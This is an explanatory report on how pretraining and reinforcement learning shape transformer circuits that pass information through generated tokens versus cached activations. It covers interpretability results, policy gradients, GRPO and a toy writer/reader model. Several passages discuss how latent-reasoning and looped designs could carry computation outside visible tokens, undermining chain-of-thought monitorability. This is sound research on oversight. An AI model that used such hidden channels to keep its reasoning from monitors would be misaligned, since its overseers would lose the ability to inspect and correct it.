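# Whether reinforcement learning produces circuits in language models that work together through generated tokens

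## What does it mean for circuits to interact through generated tokens?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next one. A model can therefore write something down and use it later, as a person adding on paper writes down a digit to carry to the next column. Developers train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text and receives a score for the result, for example for whether it solved a maths problem. That score determines how the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, change.

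Circuits interact through generated tokens when one part of the network makes the model generate a token and another part uses that token several steps later. Reinforcement learning scores the whole generation, so it could in principle adapt each part to the other. Biologists call such mutual adaptation between species co-evolution. In language models it is a conjecture, and no study has yet demonstrated it directly in a large model.

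### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the architecture in terms suited to tracing information, and interpretability researchers still use much of its vocabulary.

A forward pass is one run of the network from bottom to top. It starts by turning each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). Each layer takes in the list, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running total, which is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, is called the residual stream. Lower layers pass results to higher ones through the residual stream, which does no processing itself. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small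 models to tens of thousands in large ones.

Each position in the text has its own residual stream. In each layer, a multilayer perceptron, which is a bank of simple units called neurons, processes the stream at each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. For every position, a head computes a key, which serves as a label, and a value, which is the content to be moved. At the current position, the head also computes a query, which represents the information to look for. It compares the query with the keys of earlier positions to give each position a weight, then adds the weighted mixture of their values to the current stream. Each value is small, often 64 or 128 numbers.

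After the final layer, the network converts the last position's stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. A new forward pass begins at the new position. The program keeps the keys and values from earlier positions as cached activations, so the new pass can use them without recomputing them.

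### Features, components and circuits

Activations are the numbers a network computes for a particular input, whereas its weights stay the same across inputs. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can isolate and switch off, such as a neuron, an attention head or a feature. A circuit is a set of connected components that together cause a particular behaviour.

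*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inside the forward pass, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This intervention is similar to patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input. Ablation switches a component off altogether. Both methods show causation rather than just correlation, but the tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

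Researchers have not settled which components are the best building blocks for circuits. Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to extract features. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) reports that a plain neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Directions also call for some care, because Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) constructs a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths.

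### Two routes from an earlier step to a later one

In this report, the writer is the circuit that makes the model generate a certain token, and the reader is the circuit that uses that token at a later step. These names describe roles. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the writer and reader are parts of the same network that run at different steps, and they may share components.

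Information from the earlier step can reach the later one through the identity of the sampled token. This route is the token channel. It is narrow because the model emits one symbol from a fixed list. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a symbol carries at most log₂(vocabulary size) bits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 16.6 bits. The channel is also discrete (the token is "1" or "0", never something in between) and visible, since anyone can read the text.

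The other route is through the cached activations, which hold much more data than a token and do not appear in the text. For example, a model with 32 layers might store keys and values for 8 heads of 128 numbers each. Each layer would then store 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per position, and all 32 would store 65,536. At 16 bits per number, that is about a million bits per position, some 60,000 times the capacity of the token. This somewhat overstates the cache's advantage, because the model may not use all of that capacity. The weights and the text so far also determine the entire cache, so a program could recompute it. The cache saves later steps from repeating that computation, but the only new information at each step is which token was sampled.

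A rhyming couplet shows how information can pass between positions through activations rather than token identity. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing those features there and injecting features for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but the same intervention at other positions had no effect. A line break is the same token whatever rhyme follows, so later positions must have obtained the plan from the activations stored there. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan this way.

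Cached activations carry much more information than sampled tokens, but a model may still need the tokens because a cached result is available at later positions only to layers above the one that computed it. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the computation at position t and layer ℓ can draw on earlier states (t′, ℓ′) only where t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ. If a 32-layer model works out an intermediate result at layer 20, later positions can use it only from layer 21 onwards, which leaves 12 layers for the remaining computation. A result that emerges only at the top layer never enters the cache. A sampled token enters at the first layer, so the network can apply all 32 layers to it.

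*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out without passing through something interpretable such as a generated token. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of a single forward pass, on the order of L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width of the residual stream. (The logarithms appear because adding up n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds.) The paper calculates an upper bound of 11,662 successive operations for the largest Gemma 3 model at the maximum text length. Generating more text barely raises this depth, but it lets the model link many forward passes through tokens. An ordinary transformer has to do this for tasks that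 need more dependent steps than one pass allows, though many tasks do not need that many.

Some newer designs loosen the restriction. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses looped transformers, which run their layers several times before emitting a token, and latent-reasoning models, which feed internal states back into the first layer. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues is a latent-reasoning model that returns the top layer's state to the bottom along with the token. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) adds that a looped model that shares its cache between loops could send late results back to early computation at the next position without passing them through a token.

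It is unclear whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a hidden path back to its first layer. OpenAI's chief scientist has said the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. MBaert objects that it is unclear whether this means depth per token or over a whole generation. MBaert also found that, without written reasoning, Astra could follow roughly three times as many steps of mental calculation as the other models tested. The case for the token channel's importance would be much weaker for a model with such a hidden path.

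Training normally traces an error backwards through the network to find which small changes in the weights would have reduced it. This doesn't work through a sampled token, because tokens are discrete: a small change in the weights shifts the probabilities smoothly, but not the token drawn. Sheffield and colleagues note that even in reinforcement learning, no such signal passes from the input of one forward pass back into the output of the pass before it. Reinforcement learning usually relies instead on policy gradients, which make the tokens of high-scoring generations more likely and so give a writer credit for helping a reader.

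### A carry digit in long addition

A model might add 478 and 356 by writing a line for each column: "units 4, carry 1", then "tens 3, carry 1", then "hundreds 8". The answer is 834.

In the forward pass just after the first "carry", attention heads retrieve the 8 and the 6 from the units column, later layers determine that their sum is more than 9, and the model assigns a high probability to "1". The components that produce this "1" are the writer. A few tokens later, when the model has to produce the tens digit, attention heads retrieve the 7, the 5 and the "1" after "carry", later layers add them to make 13, and the model generates "3". The components that retrieve the "1" and add it to the other digits are the reader.

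A researcher could check this account by changing the "1" to a "0" before the model continues. If the reader circuit relies on the token, the tens digit becomes 2 and the answer becomes 824. If the model still writes 3, the written carry didn't determine that digit in this sum. The model may have recomputed the carry from the 8 and the 6, or used cached activations from the units column. The model doesn't strictly need to write carries, since a network with few layers can add using parallel methods. Writing them lets it use the simple column-by-column method without using more layers for each column.

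The writer's digit helps produce the answer only if a reader uses it, so each circuit depends on the other. The symbol they share is also partly arbitrary, since "x" would work as well as "1" if the reader treated it as one more to add. The two circuits could therefore conceivably adapt to each other. But people have been writing out carries for centuries, and such text gives pretraining plenty of opportunity to build both circuits without any reward. Reinforcement learning might then only make the model show its working more often. This would be an example of reuse, in which training changes when or how strongly a model uses circuits it already has.

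### Four claims

"Reinforcement learning produces circuits that work together through tokens" can mean several things, and they are not equally hard to establish. In order of increasing strength:

1. **Writers and readers interact through tokens.** One circuit makes the model generate a token, and the identity of that token affects what another circuit does later. The carry example would qualify if changing the digit changed the answer.
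2. **Some such pairs first appear in reinforcement learning.** The pretrained model lacked a working pair, and the model has one after training by reward.
3. **The two sides change together.** Over the course of reinforcement learning, both the writer and the reader change, and their changes go hand in hand.
4. **Each side's change depended on the other's.** The writer would have developed differently if the reader had been different, and the reader would have developed differently if the writer had been.

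Only claims 3 and 4 describe co-evolution, claim 3 in the loose sense of joint change and claim 4 in the full sense of mutual dependence. Claim 1 concerns only the finished model, so it is compatible with reuse. Claim 2 also covers the model's history, but a new pair can form when only one side adapts. For example, a pretrained model might already write "carry 1" because it saw many worked sums in training, and reinforcement learning might then build a reader for a digit that the model had not used before. The pair would be new even though the writer had not changed. A pair that dates from pretraining could also co-evolve later if reinforcement learning changed both halves.

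Claim 3 can be true without claim 4. Reward for complete working could make the writer more dependable while reward for correct answers made the reader more accurate, even if neither improvement affected the other. Shared weights make such coincidences more likely, since a single update can change both circuits. Claim 4 is about whether the writer would have developed differently if the reader had been held fixed during training, and vice versa.

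## Does next-token pretraining reward a model for leaving itself useful tokens?

Next-token pretraining rewards a model for storing useful information in its cached activations, but not for choosing tokens that will help it later. The training text is already written, so the model's predictions don't change which tokens come next.

### Training on a fixed text

Suppose the training text contains the worked sum "units 4, carry 1, tens 3". Given the text up to "carry", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true token, "1". A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The model then makes its next prediction from the true text, "carry 1", even if it had put nearly all its probability on "0". This is teacher forcing, in which the model always receives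 the true earlier tokens and never its own samples.

For a text of T tokens, the total loss is

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_(T−1), where ℓ_i = −log p(x_(i+1) | x₁, …, x_i).

Training computes the gradient of L, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. To see what this rewards, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, imagine that each position i has its own copy θ_i of the weights. The full gradient is then a sum over pairs of positions:

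∇L = Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∇_(θ_i) ℓ_j.

The gradient terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction, while those with j > i come from the losses at later positions. The later terms exist because attention at position j uses the keys and values from position i, so changing the activations at i also changes the prediction at j. If storing the sum of 8 and 6 at one position would help the model predict the tens digit later, these terms push the weights towards storing it.

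The pretraining gradient has no term for the effect of the model's prediction on the text that follows, because the training text doesn't depend on the weights. If an update changed only the output probabilities after "carry", the loss on every later token would stay the same. When a model generates its own text, the weights also affect that text, and the policy gradient used in reinforcement learning accounts for this effect.

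The online essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes the same distinction. Pretraining optimises predictions over the whole sequence, so it is not short-sighted about accuracy, but it is "consequence-blind" because the data do not depend on what the model does.

### Preparing information in the cache

The later-loss terms show that training can reward preparation, but not how much preparation it produces. A later position might also benefit from earlier activations by coincidence. Wu and colleagues say a model is pre-caching when it computes something irrelevant to its present prediction because it may help a later one. They use "breadcrumbs" for the case where whatever helps most with the present prediction also happens to help later.

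To separate the two, they deleted the terms with j > i, a method they call myopic training. Later positions could still read earlier activations, but their losses no longer affected what those activations contained. The resulting increase in loss, the myopia gap, measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

They first built a task that demands preparation. At each position the model received a random number x_n and a switch that was on with probability p. The correct output was x_n when the switch was off and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it was on. A two-layer transformer can do this well if it computes each sine when the number arrives and stores it. With p = 0.3, the ordinary model reached a loss of 0.003 and the myopic model 1.03, while a model that always output zero would score 1.26. With p = 0.01, about 90% of the sines would never be needed, yet the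 ordinary model still reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. The ordinary model's first layer contained the sine of the current number, as the pre-caching account predicts.

The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model with no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a model that read the ordinary model's stored activations but was optimised only for its current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that the ordinary model lost very little accuracy on its current prediction by helping later ones.

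Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with model size. This trend calls for some caution because the training runs started from normally pretrained models, so part of the gap may come from disrupting what they had already learned. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room for the models to prepare for much later tokens.

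Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, repeated the comparison with tiny transformers trained on simple children's stories. Normal training reached a loss of 2.53 and myopic training 3.29, a gap about six times as large as GPT-2's. A difference in method may explain some of this. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the weights that turn earlier activations into keys and values, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal too. Their myopic models therefore had less opportunity to learn to use information from earlier tokens, as well as no incentive to compute information for later ones.

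Rofin and colleagues identify a third reason why a model might compute something before it needs it, which they call circuit sharing. The same weights run at every position, so a circuit that training built for one position will also run at others where it has no immediate use. An activation that later positions use may therefore look like preparation even though training did not reward the model for computing it in advance.

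Researchers switched off individual features in the language model Gemma 2 2B and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. Features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less than others to a simple predictor of upcoming words. This favours breadcrumbs as the explanation for much of the information about future tokens that can be decoded from a model.

Preparing for later tokens nevertheless makes standard transformers measurably worse at predicting the next one. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, gave each token two processing steps, one to store information for later and one to predict the next token. This lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 in models from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The loss was still about 0.02 lower than in a design with the same extra computation but no separation. Storing and predicting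 seem to compete for the same activations, which would not happen if later losses had no influence on those activations. But all of this concerns what the model stores in its cache, not which tokens it writes.

### Planning a rhyme

In the best-known case of a language model preparing for a later token, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended a couplet with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit", as though the model had two candidate endings. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like" in the middle of the line, and suppressing them changed the wording there to suit "habit". When the researchers injected a planned word into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

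Pretraining can reward a model for planning ahead without giving a token any credit for its effect on later tokens. A human poet who intends to end a line on "rabbit" chooses earlier words that lead there, so a model predicts an earlier word such as "like" better if it has worked out the ending. The loss on that word alone therefore rewards the planning.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied a simpler version of this in the Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an" because "accountant" follows. The smallest models always predicted "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off its features for the planned word lowered its accuracy on those cases. How far ahead a model plans also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language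 Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens before generating any, while models trained to find paths encoded more about later tokens.

The rhyme result provides little evidence about whether the model passes information to itself through tokens, because the plan is in the activations at the line break. The words it writes after the line break might be more relevant. "His hunger was like a starving" makes "rabbit" a natural ending, so the model could in principle be writing those words partly to help itself reach the rhyme. To test this, a researcher would have to change the words while keeping the plan fixed.

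Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on Qwen-3 models. They steered the models towards a new rhyme, let them write a line, and removed its last word. They then compared that line with the one the model had written without steering. With the steering on, the model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line. With the steering off, the model returned to the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even from the line written for the new rhyme. In these models, at least, the intermediate words did little to bring about the planned ending. Lindsey and colleagues did not separate the two influences in Claude.

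Other models don't all store the plan in the same place. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme in every model tested, but steering at the line break worked only in some, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about the rhyme was easier to decode at the line break in larger models.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, replaced all the activations at the line break in small open models with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Planning at the line break may therefore require a larger model. Jacopin treats the result as limiting where the Claude finding applies, not as refuting it.

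Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may hold planning back. A model that fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" from the text before it makes its next prediction. They draw on *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, in which Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing fails to teach an accurate next-token predictor on some tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model would have to continue from its own mistaken "a", so training could favor planning more strongly.

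### Would a pretrained model write an unlikely but useful token?

In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue between habryka and dxu, habryka argues that a pretrained model has no incentive to write an improbable token just because it would make later ones easier. The example is a long problem whose statement might drop out of the model's limited context. Repeating the statement every few thousand tokens would help the model a great deal, but the model won't learn to do this if people don't do it in the training text.

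For example, suppose 10% of worked sums in the training text include a written carry and the other 90% go straight to the next digit. Suppose also that a model gets the answer right 99% of the time with the written carry and 60% without it. The average loss at that position is lowest, at about 0.33, when the model gives the carry a probability of 10%. Raising that probability to 90% would increase the loss to about 2.08. The loss on later tokens would not fall to compensate, because the training text contains the same carries as before. Pretraining therefore penalizes the change, even though it would raise the model's accuracy on sums it generates itself from about 64% to 95%.

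Pretraining does fit whole sequences, because by the chain rule of probability the token losses add up to the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the entire text. So habryka's claim in the dialogue that transformers do not optimise the joint probability of a sequence is too strong. The argument about useful notes needs only the narrower claim that pretraining does not measure how well the model continues from tokens it has chosen itself.

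The main reply on dxu's side is that the most likely next token is often the right next step of whatever process produced the text. If that process was a person working towards a goal, a good enough imitation will also take steps towards the goal. dxu adds that skills learned on short stretches can combine into longer ones. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained on searches of 800 positions, but its network also improves play when it guides much larger searches. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaZero learned from games it had played itself, so it did get feedback on its own choices.

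habryka and dxu largely agree about reinforcement learning. habryka would not be surprised if a few hundred to a thousand examples were enough to teach a model to remind itself of the problem. dxu thinks that if so little training is enough, the pretrained model already had the underlying ability. The self-reminders would then be reusing that ability.

### What human text already supplies

The strongest reply to habryka is that people write things to use a few lines later, such as carries, variable definitions, outlines and restated questions. A model that imitates such text learns to write these notes by predicting them, and to use them by predicting what comes next. In the addition example, predicting the "1" after "carry" trains the circuit that writes it, and predicting the next part of the text trains the circuit that adds that "1" to 7 and 5. The circuits work together because the person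 who wrote the sum followed one convention throughout.

Pretraining can therefore produce coordination through tokens without rewarding it. The reader learns from the "1" that the person wrote, never from the writer's output, so it would receive the same token even if the writer were useless. The two are not entirely independent, since they share weights and the reader's losses can reach the writer's activations through attention, but those losses give the writer no credit for choosing the right token.

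Rhyme may have a similar origin. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) attributes the rhyme features of the small models it studied to the amount of web poetry and nursery rhymes in their training text. Its direct evidence is modest. Marking the rhyming words with HTML bold tags raised the rhyme rate from 78% to 81%.

Imitating human text works less well when a model needs to write down different things than a person would. A transformer may need to write down a result just because it computed that result in a late layer, which no person has reason to do. People also leave out much of what they hold in their heads. Reinforcement learning would have the most to add in these cases.

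*How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that the consequences of a model's outputs can affect training when the training text comes from AI systems. If an earlier model learned to write useful notes through reinforcement learning, and its solutions were included in a later model's pretraining data, the later model could learn both to write and to read those notes before receiving any reward of its own.

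It is therefore reasonable to assume that a pretrained model already has many working pairs of writers and readers. Finding such a pair after reinforcement learning is weak evidence of co-evolution, because it would be almost as likely if reinforcement learning had only reused an existing pair. A large increase in how often the model writes the note is also weak evidence, because in the invented example reward could raise the rate from 10% to 90% without changing the reader. A pair would be stronger evidence if human text rarely used the token that way and inserting the token didn't help the pretrained model.

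## How does reinforcement learning credit both the circuit that writes a token and the circuit that reads it?

Reinforcement learning credits the circuit that writes a token because the reward for the whole generation depends partly on how later steps use that token. The same update trains the circuit that reads the token, using text the writing circuit has just produced. Each circuit's training signal therefore depends on how the other currently behaves, unlike in next-token pretraining. The practical effect depends largely on how well the two circuits already work together when training starts.

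### The policy gradient

A rollout is one complete generation sampled from the model. Let x be the prompt, y = y₁, …, y_T the tokens of a rollout, and R(y) its reward, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model produces this rollout with probability π(y), its average reward is

J = Σ_y π(y) R(y).

The weights affect how likely each text is, but not the reward a given text receives. The gradient is therefore Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y). Nobody could compute this sum directly, because it covers every possible text. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), so

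∇J = Σ_y π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y).

This is an average over texts that the model itself produces, so a developer can estimate it from a sample of rollouts. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

∇J = E[ R(y) · Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1)) ].

In other words, the developer samples a rollout, scores it, and makes each of its tokens more likely in proportion to the score.

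The formula works even though an error signal cannot pass backwards through a sampled token. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version for any computation that mixes smooth steps with random draws. Each draw contributes the gradient of its log-probability, multiplied by the sum of the losses it influences. The method needs the reward's value but not its derivative, and it works for discrete draws such as tokens.

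If the text up to and including the writer's token is held fixed, the average multiplier on that token's log-probability, taken over everything that could follow, is the model's chance of ending with a correct answer. Suppose the model has just written "carry" in the sum 478 + 356, and it reaches the right answer in 80% of continuations after a "1" but only 10% after a "0". The average update makes "1" more likely. If the model ignored the carry and succeeded 80% of the time after either digit, the average update from this choice would be zero. The reader's behaviour determines those percentages, so it also determines how training changes the writer.

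Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged and usually makes individual estimates less noisy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. The model generates G rollouts with rewards r₁, …, r_G, and rollout i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

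If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards give no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often sample many more answers per prompt with GRPO than with older methods, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing answers to the same prompt. GRPO also limits how far one batch can move any token's probability, and its standard form includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

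### A writer and a reader that share one bit

A very small example shows how the two sides can affect each other. A model must report a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The writer sees b and emits a token equal to b with probability p. The reader cannot see b, and answers with the same value as the token with probability q. The answer is right if the writer copies and the reader copies, or if both reverse. The expected reward is therefore

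R = pq + (1−p)(1−q),

with gradients

dR/dp = 2q − 1 and dR/dq = 2p − 1.

The writer's gradient contains only the reader's probability, and the reader's gradient contains only the writer's.

| p | q | R | dR/dp | dR/dq | Where exact gradient steps lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | nowhere |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | +0.2 | +0.2 | token equals b |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.52 | −0.2 | −0.2 | token is the reverse of b |
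| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.49 | −0.1 | +0.2 | token equals b |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 | −0.2 | +0.2 | back to 0.5 and 0.5 |

At p = q = 0.5, both gradients are zero. The token carries no information about b, so following it more often wouldn't raise the reward, and making it more informative wouldn't help either because the reader's output doesn't depend on it. At p = q = 0.6, both gradients are +0.2, and increasing either p or q increases the gradient for the other. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from 0.5 grows by a fifth at each update, and the pair reaches a perfect code in nine steps. Starting from 0.4, the same process leads to the reversed code, which gets the same reward.

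When the writer and reader start with opposite tendencies, the outcome depends on whether p + q is above or below 1. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.45, the writer is more likely to copy than the reader is to reverse. The reader switches to mostly copying first, and then both become more likely to copy.

This pair meets the strictest definition of co-evolution, in which each side's change depends on the other's. If a researcher froze the reader at q = 0.6, the writer would learn to copy b, whereas at q = 0.4 it would learn to reverse b.

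In practice the pair would not stay at 0.5 for long, because training uses sampled rollouts instead of the exact average. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) proves that, for a right-or-wrong reward, the expected squared size of the gradient is largest when the model succeeds half the time. This is consistent with the zero in the table, because large individual updates can cancel on average. Here the updates are pure noise, which eventually pushes the pair towards one code or the other.

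Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, give this kind of learning a formal basis. They consider several agents that receive the same reward and act on different observations. If every agent follows the gradient for its own parameters at the same time, the updates are identical to those of a single learner adjusting all the parameters together. No agent needs to know what the others chose. (Such set-ups are close relatives of the signalling games that economists and biologists study.)

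Peshkin and colleagues also describe a game in which shared reward can fail to produce coordination. One agent chooses between a safe branch worth 5 points and a risky branch where the agents gain 10 points if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. If the second agent chooses either action with a probability between 25% and 75%, the first agent does at least as well on the safe branch. The second agent then gets no experience of the risky branch, so it doesn't learn to become more predictable. A language model could get stuck similarly. If it can often answer directly, and the circuit that reads its notes makes poor use of them, training may lead it to stop writing notes before that circuit has learned to use them.

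### The same pair under teacher forcing

Suppose instead that the model learns from a fixed text in which the note equals b in a share f of cases. The writer's loss is −f log p − (1−f) log(1−p), so training pushes p upwards by

f/p − (1−f)/(1−p).

This expression does not contain q, so with f = 0.9 and p = 0.6, the push on p is +1.25 whether the reader copies the token, reverses it or ignores it. If q were 0.4, raising p would make the model worse at the task when it wrote its own notes, but teacher forcing would still raise p. Likewise, the reader's loss depends on how the notes relate to the answers in the text, not on p. The writer and reader can still end up with the same code, but only because both learned it from the text.

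The difference comes from the reward rather than from the policy-gradient formula. Suppose a developer samples rollouts from the model, keeps the correct ones, and trains on them by ordinary next-token prediction. At p = q = 0.6, the writer copied b in 0.36/0.52, or about 69%, of the correct rollouts, so training on them would raise p. With p still at 0.6 but q at 0.4, the writer copied b in only half of the correct rollouts, so p would fall. The writer's training signal depends on q because the reader affects which rollouts are kept. In pretraining on other people's text, the model's own reader doesn't affect which texts are used.

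### When the reader can bypass the token

A reader in a real transformer can often find b without the token, because attention gives it access to the cached activations from the position where the writer ran. Suppose it does this in a share k of cases and is then right with probability c, whatever the token says. The expected reward becomes

R = kc + (1−k)[pq + (1−p)(1−q)],

and the writer's gradient shrinks to (1−k)(2q−1). At q = 0.6 and k = 0.9, it falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The reader's gradient for using the token shrinks by the same factor.

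Training can also change k. The gradient of R with respect to k is c minus the success rate through the token. With c = 0.9 and p = q = 0.6, the gradient is 0.90 − 0.52 = 0.38, nearly twice the gradient for improving the writer with no bypass. So where cached activations already hold the answer in usable form, the gradient favours the bypass, and each increase in k makes the answer depend less on the token.

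The bypass also has a more informative training signal. Ordinary backpropagation can compute how each cached activation should change to make the reader's answer more likely, whereas the choice of token can improve only by trial and error across many rollouts.

The bypass stops working when the reader needs the result in an early layer but the writer computes it in a late one. Then c is close to chance, reward does not favor a larger k, and the writer still receives most of its gradient. Reinforcement learning is therefore more likely to produce a pair of circuits that work together through a token when the task needs more dependent steps than one forward pass can perform.

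### Shared weights

The proof by Peshkin and colleagues assumes that each agent has its own parameters. In a transformer, the circuit that writes a token and the circuit that reads it share weights, so an update that improves one can also change the other.

Sharing weights between the writer and the reader can help or hurt. Suppose one number s controls both habits, so that p = q = s. The gradient is then 4s − 2, and the pair moves to a working code from either side of 0.5. But if raising s makes the writer copy more and the reader copy less, so that p = s and q = 1 − s, the reward is 2s(1−s), which is highest at s = 0.5, where the answer is no better than a guess. Real networks have billions of weights and can usually separate the two habits, so total failure of this kind seems unlikely.

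Shared weights make it harder to tell reuse from co-evolution, because both circuits may change together even if only one contributed to the reward. They do not clearly favour either.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

A real rollout has thousands of decisions, compared with two in the bit example. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 generates about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and that agents that use tools routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so in a penalized rollout, a bad tool call near the start gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound steps after it.

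Over many rollouts, the errors average out. A token that makes no difference appears equally often in better and worse rollouts for the same prompt, so its updates tend to cancel, although training can accidentally reinforce it in the meantime. Larger effects take fewer rollouts to detect. Suppose half of the rollouts contain a certain note and about half succeed. The difference in success rate between rollouts with and without the note then has a standard error of about 1/√n after n rollouts. If the note raises success by 40 percentage points, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 25 rollouts, but if it raises success by 2 points, this takes about 10,000.

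In the bit example, this difference is 2q − 1. The writer's contribution would become detectable after about 25 rollouts if the reader follows the token 70% of the time, but only after about 10,000 if it does so 51% of the time. Reward therefore reinforces writing a token much sooner if the model already relies on that token. This favours reuse, because a new pair starts with a reader that barely responds to the token. Co-evolution is still possible, since a weak link will strengthen itself if noise doesn't erase it first.

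Zhang's survey counts 56 methods designed mainly to assign credit more precisely. One of them, from *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), uses the model's attention to find the tokens through which information reaches the answer, and gives those tokens a larger share of the reward or penalty. This could help credit a circuit that writes an important token. But attention to a position may retrieve cached activations that have little to do with which token the model sampled there, so the method could also reward a token for information those activations carried.

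Some training set-ups give no credit to the circuit that writes the tokens. Long-running coding agents often replace their earlier conversation with a short summary when they approach their length limit. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains that the policy gradient is undefined across such a rewrite, because the model never sampled the new history as part of a continuous text. The article's workaround is to treat everything up to and including the summary as a fixed prompt and to train only on what follows. Reward then teaches the model to use the summary but not to write a better one.

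### A few bits of reward

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token. At that rate, 23,000 tokens of text would provide about 69,000 times as much information as the reward for one rollout of the same length.

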